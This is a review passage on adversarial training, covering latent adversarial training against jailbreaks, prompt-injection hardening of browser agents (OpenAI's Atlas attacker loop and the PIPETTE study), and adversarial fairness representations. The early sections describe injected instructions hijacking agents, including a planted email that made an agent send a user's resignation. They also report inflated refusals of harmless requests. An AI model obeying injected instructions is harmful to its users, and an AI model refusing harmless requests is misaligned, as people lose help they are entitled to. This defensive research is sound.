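The largest gains over earlier latent methods came against an attack that disguises requests as code. An experiment on Qwen2.5 supports the explanation that variety matters. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single targeted direction.

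Even the better method roughly doubled Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests. The requests tested resemble harmful ones, which may explain why the problem barely appeared in Sheshadri and colleagues' figures. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 other requests from the same benchmark, so refusals could be more common on harmless requests unlike those in the benchmark.

### Training on 66 harmless statements

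Merzouk and colleagues reported in July 2026 that latent training may not need harmful examples. They used 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with the undesirable ones. The attack altered the embeddings and four internal layers to make the model agree, and training taught it to keep disagreeing.

On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly zero. Training took minutes on one processor and used 1/75 as many examples as targeted latent training. Scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness barely changed, although the researchers stopped after 30 training steps because ability declined with more. On Llama 3 8B, targeted latent training was slightly better against some attacks.

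The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of a difficult set of harmless requests that look harmful, the personality-trained version refused 66%, and a version with targeted latent training refused 99%. The personality-trained version's robustness therefore does not come from refusing everything, though some of it may come from greater caution.

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that models' representations of agreeable, responsible behaviour overlap with their representations of avoiding harm. All the models they tested had already been trained to follow instructions, so the method may strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, but their results do not show that it could create one.

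### Prompt injection and learned attackers

Language models increasingly work as agents that read web pages and emails and take actions for a user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that material, for example to make the agent forward private documents. The agent should ignore the hidden instructions and still finish the user's task, so refusing is not enough.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), from December of that year, describes a training loop for the agent in its Atlas browser:

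1. A language model acting as the attacker proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, trains the attacker on its successes and failures.
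5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve other safeguards.

The loop found one attack in which a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. OpenAI gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users but published no figures on how much more robust it was. The company said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Other learned attackers train by self-play or against increasingly robust models, according to *AutoPI* (2026).

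### Why more attacks can produce a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack, as Zorz reported in November 2026 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The study compared two learned attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

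He and colleagues retrained two models on each collection in two ways. Supervised training had the agent copy correct actions, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the user's task without following the injection. They then tested each agent with three new attacks on 40 tasks. Zorz notes that they chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack, including results for a third attacker that He and colleagues designed themselves:

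| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11. The other two gaps are one or two tasks out of 40. More data is not harmful in itself, since PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence every time.

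He and colleagues attribute this to the two older attackers reusing a few tricks. Rewarding an attacker for every success gives it little incentive to search for new methods once it has found one that works. Both attackers include incentives for variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

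To test this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each injection redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. They scored from 0 to 1 how well each collection's strategies explained injections from a different source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 early in training, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. PIPETTE, which gives its attacker extra reward for successful injections that known strategies do not explain, reached about 0.60. The collections also differed in size and sampling, so variety may not account for the whole difference in robustness.

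Standard retraining also made the agents worse at ordinary work. Before retraining, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of tasks that contained no injection, but after supervised training on RL-Hammer's collection it completed only 15.5%. PIPETTE's own retraining method avoided this loss, and the model completed 41.2%. The method teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user's request, and it scores individual tokens as well as the final outcome. If a token has a probability of 0.6 when the trainer tells the agent to ignore the injection and 0.2 when the trainer tells it to obey the injection, the token's score is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, and training makes the token more likely.

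In one test, an attacker could revise each injection up to 248 times in response to the agent's behaviour. It succeeded on 12.5% to 92.5% of the 40 tasks against three earlier trained defences, each on a different model. Against PIPETTE on the same models, it succeeded on 2.5% to 10%, even though it had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE.

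## How does the same min-max game remove an attribute from a representation?

To remove an attribute, the trainer uses the attribute adversary's gradient to update the encoder so that the adversary's predictions get worse. If the adversary is the best possible one, this reduces the information about the attribute in the representation. Real adversaries are weaker, and the two networks often fail to reach a stable equilibrium.

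### From matching data sources to hiding gender

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber trained networks to produce representations whose parts were independent. Its current form comes from domain adaptation, the problem of training a network on labelled data from one source so that it works on unlabelled data from another. Ganin and Lempitsky published their method in September 2014, and Ajakan, Germain and colleagues described a similar one that December in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*. The two groups then combined their work in a 2015 paper by Ganin and colleagues.

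In a domain-adversarial network, the attribute to remove is the source of the data. Each training batch is half labelled examples from one source and half unlabelled examples from the other. The task head learns only from the labelled half, while the adversary learns from both halves to predict each example's source.

The method rests on a theorem by Shai Ben-David and collaborators. Leaving out terms that shrink as the amount of data grows, it states:

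error on the new source ≤ error on the labelled source + distance between the sources + C

The distance measures how well a classifier of a given kind can tell the two sources apart. C is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that kind could achieve on both sources. Ordinary training lowers the first term, and the adversarial game lowers the distance. The game does not lower C, so hiding the source does not guarantee correct answers.

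Ganin and colleagues tested the method on images of digits and traffic signs:

| Labelled source → new source | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial training | Trained on the new source's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST digits blended into colour photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-generated numbers → SVHN house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
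| Computer-generated traffic signs → real ones | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The method failed to adapt a network from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. For a small network trained to judge Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested on reviews of another, the adversary raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on average.

Edwards and Storkey had the adversary predict a person's gender or race instead of the source of the data. They tested the method on the Adult dataset, census records from which a classifier predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, and on hospital records of diabetes patients. On both, they compared it with an earlier method that assigns people to clusters that reveal little about the attribute. The adversarial method had the better combined score for every weighting of accuracy against equal treatment that they tried.

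The same game also removed text from photographs of faces. The adversary learned to detect whether a picture contained text, and the other network learned to redraw pictures so that the adversary could not distinguish those with text from those without. The redrawn faces were plausible, although training never included the same photograph with and without text.

### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky turned the two sides' opposing objectives into these updates, where μ is the size of each step:

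- Encoder: θ_enc ← θ_enc − μ(∂L_task/∂θ_enc − λ × ∂L_adv/∂θ_enc)
- Task head: θ_task ← θ_task − μ × ∂L_task/∂θ_task
- Adversary: θ_adv ← θ_adv − μ × ∂L_adv/∂θ_adv

The encoder's update differs from ordinary gradient descent on both losses only in the minus sign in front of λ. Suppose that increasing one encoder parameter would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent would reduce the parameter by 0.8μ. With λ = 1, the encoder's update increases it by 0.2μ, because the benefit of hiding the attribute outweighs the harm to the task.

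To implement this update in standard software, Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient flowing back to the encoder by −λ on the backward pass. The gradient for the adversary's own parameters is computed before this reversal, so it keeps its usual sign. A single forward and backward pass can then update all three parts.

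At the start of training, the adversary has learned almost nothing and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised λ gradually from 0 to 1:

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 halfway through. The schedule applies only to the encoder, so the adversary learns at full speed from the beginning. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the constant 10.

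In domain adaptation, choosing λ by trial and error is awkward because the new source has no labels to test on. For their smaller networks, Ganin and colleagues trained a classifier in the usual way and used it to label the new source. They then trained a second classifier in the opposite direction, using those guessed labels, and tested it on the original source, where they knew the true labels. They kept the settings that gave the second classifier the fewest errors.

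### Taking turns

Edwards and Storkey updated the two sides alternately:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and move the adversary's parameters a step in the direction that lowers its loss.
2. On the next batch, hold the adversary fixed and move the encoder and task head a step in the direction that lowers the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.

They also added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the original input from the representation. Its reconstruction error becomes another term in the encoder's loss. Without a decoder, training may discard everything the current task does not need, which is a problem if someone later wants to use the representation for another task.

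Alternating updates need more passes through the networks than gradient reversal, but they allow several adversary updates for each encoder update. This helps because the encoder can only learn to remove information about the attribute that the adversary has learned to detect.

### What the game optimises

Let A be the attribute and Z the representation. For each representation z, the adversary gives a probability q(a|z) to each value a of the attribute, while p(a|z) is the true probability. The adversary's average cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

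E[−ln q(A|Z)] = H(A|Z) + E[KL(p(A|Z) ‖ q(A|Z))]

H(A|Z) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the representation is known. The KL divergence, also used in TRADES, is never negative and equals zero only when the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. The best adversary therefore has a loss of H(A|Z).

An adversary that ignores the representation can do no better than H(A), the overall uncertainty about the attribute. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which measures how much the representation reveals about the attribute:

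I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

The encoder cannot change the attribute's entropy H(A), which depends only on the data, so raising the best adversary's loss by 0.05 lowers the mutual information between the representation and the attribute by exactly 0.05. This information reaches zero only when the two are statistically independent. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer gave this argument for a classifier's output in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016), and the same steps hold for a representation.

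The argument holds only if the adversary is the best possible one. A worse adversary has a higher loss, so subtracting its loss from H(A) understates how much information remains.

Suppose two groups are equally common and the representation is a single number Z, which is 1 for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, and 0 for everyone else. With 100 people in each group:

| | First group | Second group | Best adversary's answer |
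|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 80 | 40 | First group, with probability 2/3 |
| Z = 0 | 20 | 60 | Second group, with probability 3/4 |

The uncertainty about the group is 0.637 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) when Z = 1 and 0.562 when Z = 0. Since Z = 1 for 60% of people, the adversary's average loss is 0.6 × 0.637 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.607. Guessing has a loss of 0.693, so 0.086 nats of information about the group remain. The adversary predicts the group correctly for 140 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 70%.

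An under-trained adversary might predict the same groups but give each prediction a probability of only 55%. Its accuracy would still be 70%, but its loss would be 0.658, which would suggest that only 0.035 nats of information remained. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) likewise concludes that a stronger adversary may recover what a weak one missed. To remove all the information, the encoder has to make Z = 1 equally common in both groups, for example at 60%.

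### Hiding the attribute from the output only

Physicists often train classifiers on simulated particle collisions, although they are unsure of some conditions in the real experiment. Louppe and colleagues wanted the classifier's scores to have the same distribution whatever those conditions were. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a pivot. The review *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) credits them with the field's first adversarial method for this problem.

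Their adversary receives only the classifier's final score, so the hidden layers can still contain the attribute as long as the score does not reveal it. Removing the attribute from the score is enough if nobody will use the hidden layers for anything else.

The attribute can be a continuous quantity instead of a group. The adversary then predicts a probability curve over the attribute's possible values by adding several bell curves together. The adversary's loss is minus the logarithm of the curve's height at the true value. The rest of the game is unchanged.

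Louppe and colleagues proved that solving the min-max problem finds a classifier that is as accurate as possible and independent of the attribute, if one exists. They did not prove that their alternating updates reach the solution. Often no such classifier exists, because the attribute affects which answers are correct, and λ then sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence.

They tested the method on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The classifier had to distinguish jets produced by W bosons, which could be a sign of a new heavy particle, from ordinary jets. The attribute to remove was pileup, the additional proton collisions that overlap with the one of interest. Each example had either no pileup or about 50 extra collisions. The adversary saw only the scores of ordinary jets, because the search for a new particle tests whether ordinary jets alone could explain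 the data.

They measured the expected statistical significance of a discovery when 100 W-boson jets are added to 1,000 ordinary ones, allowing for uncertainty about pileup. Without the adversary, the significance peaked at about 7. With λ = 10, it peaked at about 7.8, because the reduced dependence on pileup more than made up for the lost accuracy. With λ = 500, the peak fell because the classifier lost too much accuracy.

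### Stopping the task from helping the adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, also gave the adversary the predictor's output, but changed how the predictor learns from it. Let g_task and g_adv be the gradients of the task loss and the adversary's loss with respect to the predictor's weights. The weights move against the direction:

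g_task − proj(g_task) − α × g_adv

Here α corresponds to λ, and proj(g_task) is the part of g_task that lies along g_adv. Without the projection, the rule is gradient reversal, and a step can make the attribute easier to find if this helps the task enough.

Suppose g_task = (2, 3), g_adv = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the direction is (1, 3). A step of 0.01 against it lowers the task loss by 0.11 but also lowers the adversary's loss by 0.01. Subtracting the projection, (2, 0), changes the direction to (−1, 3). A step of the same size then lowers the task loss by 0.07 and raises the adversary's loss by 0.01. The drawback is that when the two aims agree, the projection removes the part of the step that would have served both.

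In a test on artificial data, a predictor trained adversarially learned to use an attribute to cancel that attribute's effect on another input. The inputs were the attribute r, which was 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which was on average 1 higher when r was 1. Ordinary training gave a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Adversarial training gave about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which depends only on u − r, and u − r has the same distribution whether r is 0 or 1. Deleting r from the inputs would have left its effect on u in place.

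In their main experiment, on the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues wanted men and women to have the same error rates. They therefore gave the adversary each person's true income bracket as well as the predictor's output. The adversary could then gain only from what the output revealed about a person's sex beyond what the true bracket already revealed. The results on 16,281 test records were:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
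|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners wrongly predicted to earn over $50,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Higher earners wrongly predicted to earn less | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and neither of the remaining differences between men and women was statistically significant. The gap among higher earners narrowed, almost entirely because the predictor missed more men.

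### Giving each group equal weight

Someone who shares a representation may not know what others will predict from it, so an adversary that reads the output is of little use to them. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this case, called LAFTR. Its adversary reads the representation itself, and training alternates between the encoder and the adversary. The encoder minimises a weighted sum of the task loss, a decoder's reconstruction error and the adversary's score.

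LAFTR replaces the adversary's cross-entropy loss with a group-normalised score, which the adversary tries to raise:

score = average correctness on group 0 + average correctness on group 1 − 1

The adversary outputs a number from 0 to 1, and its correctness is 1 minus the distance between that number and the true group label. An adversary that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. In the earlier example with two equal groups, an adversary that guesses the first group when Z = 1 and the second otherwise is right for 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its score is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, the difference between the groups' rates of Z = 1. The best adversary's score therefore limits how differently any later classifier can treat the groups.

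The change matters most when one group is small. Madras and colleagues give an example equivalent to 1,000 people, 950 of them in the majority. Z is 1 for 30 people in the majority and 20 in the minority. Even among people with Z = 1, most are in the majority, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy always predicts the majority and gets a group-normalised score of 0. An adversary trained on the group-normalised score predicts the minority whenever Z = 1 and scores 920/950 + 20/50 − 1 = 0.368.

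This example somewhat overstates the weakness of cross-entropy. The encoder learns from the adversary's probabilities rather than its final choice of group, and the best adversary's probability for the minority rises from 3% when Z = 0 to 40% when Z = 1. Its loss is 0.167, compared with 0.199 for guessing, so the encoder still receives a small signal. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the group-normalised score can be hard to optimise with gradients.

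A second version of the score also separates people by their correct label, which targets equal error rates. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) compared the two versions on the Adult dataset. With the first, men's and women's rates of positive predictions differed by 0.029, but the gaps in their error rates added up to 0.244. With the second, that sum fell to 0.074, but the difference in positive prediction rates rose to 0.125.

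Madras and colleagues tested whether the benefits carry over to new tasks, using records of over 60,000 patients. The attribute was whether a patient was over 70. They trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its representations to predict ten types of insurance claim that were not used to train the encoder. They measured unfairness by adding up the gaps between the age groups in the two error rates.

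Over the ten tasks, the average gap was 0.16 with LAFTR and 0.26 for classifiers trained directly on the records. An adversary that was given only the output for the original task barely reduced it, to 0.25. LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven tasks, with only slightly lower accuracy than the other transferred representations. Some information about age remained, as a later probe predicted it correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for guessing.

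Researchers still put the adversary on a hidden layer. *FairITR* (2026) does so in a method for choosing between medical treatments.

### Why training is unstable

In the attribute game, each network's updates change the loss surface for the other, whereas in ordinary training the surface stays fixed. The encoder may therefore lower the current adversary's accuracy without removing any information.

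In the example with two equal groups, suppose the adversary predicts the attribute as well as possible and then stops learning. The encoder could swap the meanings of Z = 0 and Z = 1, which would make the adversary usually wrong. The adversary's loss would rise from 0.607 to 0.982, above the 0.693 it would get by guessing, but the representation would still hold 0.086 nats of information about the attribute. Once the adversary learned the new code, the encoder could swap back. A loss above the guessing level is therefore a sign that the adversary is out of date, not that the attribute is well hidden.

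*Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) proves that gradient reversal does not behave like gradient descent on a single loss, and gives conditions under which it settles near a solution. A simple game shows what can go wrong when such conditions fail. One side adjusts x to lower the product xy, and the other adjusts y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 and update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outwards, and after 100 steps they are 64% further from the balance point than at the start. If they take turns, they circle the balance point without reaching it.

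The adversary's strength is also hard to set. The information argument requires the best possible adversary, but Edwards and Storkey point out that the encoder gets weak gradients from a very strong adversary and uninformative ones from a very weak one. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) also notes that gradient reversal is prone to vanishing gradients.

With cross-entropy loss, the encoder gets almost no signal when the attribute is easiest to find. If the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 99%, the loss changes at a rate of only 0.01 as the encoder changes the adversary's logit. One remedy is to train the encoder to make the adversary predict the wrong group, rather than to raise the adversary's loss on the correct one, which increases the rate to 0.99.

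Evidence for this remedy is mixed. Ganin and Lempitsky tried it and saw no significant improvement. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that using it with alternating updates made training more stable in some early experiments, but advises trying both approaches.

Other remedies try to keep the two sides in balance. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains the classifier and the adversary separately first, then adjusts λ automatically once they compete.

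Zhang and colleagues found their method "often touchy", and poor settings made it diverge quickly. Their first runs on the Adult dataset tended to equalise the rates of positive predictions instead of the error rates. They got better results by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps, t, while shrinking the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t. After 10,000 steps, α is 100, but the step size is so small that the adversary's effect on the weights at each step is a hundredth of what it was at the start.

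Instability also shows up as large differences between runs. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared adversarial training with a fixed penalty, which needs no second network, on the Adult dataset. With the adversary, the gap between men and women in positive predictions was 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points, and accuracy was 81.6% ± 1.3. With the penalty, the gap was 2.1 ± 0.9 points and accuracy was 83.0% ± 0.5. The paper attributes the adversary's more variable accuracy to the difficulty of optimising adversarial objectives, but the penalty was the paper's own proposal, so its settings may have been tuned more carefully than the adversary's.

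## What does removing an attribute guarantee, and what does it cost?

If two groups' representations have exactly the same distribution, every classifier that uses only the representation gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate. If the correct answer is positive more often in one group than in the other, the classifier will therefore make some mistakes. Whether those mistakes are acceptable depends largely on why the groups differ and whether the labels are accurate.

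### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires a classifier to give positive predictions to the same share of each group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares for two groups.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which compares only people with the same correct label. Among people whose correct label is positive, both groups must get positive predictions at the same rate. The same must hold among people whose correct label is negative.

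Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would. The shares 0.5 and 0.3 are the groups' base rates. The table compares two ways of lending:

| | Parity rule: group A | Parity rule: group B | Odds rule: group A | Odds rule: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who would repay | 40 of 50 | 30 of 30 | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
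| Loans to people who would default | 0 of 50 | 10 of 70 | 5 of 50 | 7 of 70 |
| Total loans | 40 | 40 | 45 | 31 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 10 | 15 | 13 |

The parity rule satisfies demographic parity but not equalized odds, because it accepts 80% of the reliable borrowers in group A and all of those in group B. The odds rule accepts 80% of reliable borrowers and 10% of defaulters in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its demographic parity gap is 0.14. A bank that predicted every repayment correctly would also satisfy equalized odds, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.2.

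### A limit on every later classifier

Total variation distance measures how much the distributions of the two groups' representations differ. For any yes-or-no question about a representation, the answer is yes for some share of each group, and the distance is the largest difference between the two shares that any question can produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

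In the previous section's example, Z was 1 for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, and 0 for everyone else. Whether we ask if Z is 1 or if Z is 0, the share of yes answers differs by 0.4 between the groups. No other question separates the groups, so the distance is 0.4.

This distance limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier that reads only the representation:

1. The classifier's prediction is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the representation.
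2. Its parity gap is the difference between the groups' shares of yes answers.
3. No question gives a difference larger than the distance, so the gap cannot be larger either.

A classifier whose only input is Z therefore has a gap of at most 0.4, regardless of its task or who trains it. A classifier that accepts everyone with Z = 1 has a gap of exactly 0.4.

The distance also determines how well an adversary can do. Balanced accuracy is the average of the adversary's accuracy on the two groups. If it guesses "first group" for a share s₁ of the first group and a share s₂ of the second, it is right about s₁ of the first and 1 − s₂ of the second:

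balanced accuracy = (s₁ + 1 − s₂) / 2 = (1 + s₁ − s₂) / 2

The best adversary maximizes s₁ − s₂, and that maximum is the distance. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + distance)/2, which is 70% here, as before. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) states the same limit in terms of errors. The parity gap is at most 1 minus twice the lowest possible balanced error rate, so an error rate of 30% again gives a limit of 0.4.

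### Why a trained adversary gives no guarantee

Any adversary's balanced accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance, but a guarantee requires an upper bound. If a trained adversary reaches 55%, the distance is at least 0.1 and could be much larger.

Suppose Z is 0 for everyone in one group and is equally often −1 or +1 in an equally large second group. A simple adversary multiplies Z by one weight, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability. Any weight that improves its predictions for the +1s worsens those for the −1s by at least as much, so it learns a weight of zero. It then gives everyone a probability of 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the encoder gets no signal to change Z. Yet a later classifier that accepts everyone whose Z is not 0 would accept all of the second group and none of the first, a parity gap of 1.

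McNamara and colleagues criticised earlier adversarial methods for relying on one particular learner's failure to find the attribute. They added that someone who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to test a representation with a weak learner, because that makes the representation look fair.

One alternative is a guarantee with a stated chance of being wrong. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), the user chooses a limit on unfairness and a confidence level. The algorithm either returns a representation that meets the limit with at least that confidence or reports that it found none. Linear erasure methods can work without a trained adversary, but their guarantees cover only linear classifiers.

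### Giving the adversary the correct label

An adversary that also receives the correct label pushes the encoder towards equalized odds. Suppose the bank's representation records only whether each applicant would repay. An ordinary adversary can predict "group A" for those who would repay and "group B" for the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 60%. An adversary that also receives the label gets no new information from this representation, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The encoder can therefore keep the information the bank needs.

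There are now two distances, one between the groups' reliable borrowers and one between their defaulters. Madras and colleagues, whose LAFTR method has a version of this kind, proved that the best such adversary's score is an upper limit on the difference between the groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates, for any classifier that uses the representation.

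Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, trained a separate adversary for each label. They proved that if both distances are zero, every classifier that reads the representation satisfies equalized odds, and its parity gap is no larger than the difference in base rates. The share of a group that gets a positive prediction is:

false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

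Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so any parity gap comes from their different base rates. For the odds rule, the gap is the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, or 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14.

Reducing this gap further while keeping equalized odds soon makes the classifier useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a minimum error rate for any classifier that satisfies equalized odds:

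error ≥ share of the rarer label × (1 − parity gap / difference in base rates)

Of the bank's 200 applicants, 40% would repay. With a parity gap of 0.05, the error rate would be at least 0.4 × (1 − 0.05/0.2) = 30%. With no gap, it would be at least 40%, the same rate the bank would get by refusing everyone.

The guarantee also covers only the task whose labels the adversary received. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that if two tasks differ, and the groups' base rates differ in at least one of them, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for both tasks and also allow perfect accuracy on both. If a representation allowed perfect accuracy on both, someone could use either task's perfect classifier for the other task, and at least one of these swaps would violate equalized odds.

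### The cost of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly, then:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in base rates

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The parity rule in the table reaches that minimum, with 10% in each group.

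The proof compares the number of positive predictions with the number of positive labels. If the bank lends to 40 of the 100 people in each group, it must wrongly refuse at least ten in group A, where 50 would repay, and wrongly accept at least ten in group B, where 30 would. In general, if the bank accepts a share s of both groups, its error rates are at least |s − 0.5| in group A and |s − 0.3| in group B. These add up to at least 0.2 for every s, because the distances from s to 0.5 and 0.3 cannot add up to less than the distance between those two points.

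The theorem holds for any method of achieving parity, adversarial or not. It also gives the two groups' error rates equal weight, however small one group is. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, the bank could lend to half of each group and make no errors in group A. The error rate would be 20% in group B but only 1% overall, so a trainer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the errors in group B.

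Zhao and Gordon showed that allowing a parity gap lowers the minimum error by the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.05 lowers it from 0.2 to 0.15. For a representation, the minimum is the difference in base rates minus the total variation distance between the groups' distributions. At a distance of 0.4, as in the two-group example, these base rates would impose no minimum.

The minimum is also zero when the base rates are equal, or when the goal is only equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies. A minimum of zero does not guarantee an accurate classifier, since the representation may have lost other useful information. Parity may also add few errors to a classifier that already makes many.

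Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. Exact parity would therefore require error rates that add up to at least 0.197, but an ordinary network's already added up to 0.275:

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% |
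| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 barely reduced the gap further and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. The difference between men's and women's error rates stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 throughout. Zhao and Gordon had proved that similar representations lead to similar error rates across groups when the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups and the labels contain little noise. They suggest that neither condition held well here.

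### The case for hiding group membership

The cost theorem counts errors against the recorded labels, which may be biased. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting whether offenders will reoffend when the records show only arrests. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest so few reoffenders in one group that its recorded rate is 30%. A perfect prediction of reoffending would satisfy demographic parity, but it would disagree with the records for the 20% of that group who reoffend without being arrested, and the theorem counts those disagreements as errors.

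Nobody can observe the true rates directly, so the choice depends on an assumption. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes two opposing ones. Under "what you see is what you get", the data closely match the qualities that should decide the outcome. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in those qualities, so any difference in the data comes from how they were measured.

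*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) adds that accurate measurements can still reflect injustice. People born with the same potential may develop different abilities because they went to different schools. Someone who favours parity for this reason accepts a real loss of accuracy for the sake of justice. However, the paper gives two counterexamples to the rule that parity is right exactly when group differences come from injustice or measurement error, so knowing the source of the differences is not enough to decide whether parity is right.

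Demographic parity also has practical advantages. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that demographic parity doesn't need correct labels, which are often scarce. It also resembles a rule of thumb in US employment law, under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. If the table showed hiring decisions, the odds rule would fail this test, because 31% is 69% of 45%.

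The best argument for changing the representation, instead of just one classifier's output, is that it can also constrain later users. Madras and colleagues had in mind users who may ignore fairness or even want to discriminate. If the groups' representations are identically distributed, none of these users can produce a parity gap from the representation alone.

### The case against it

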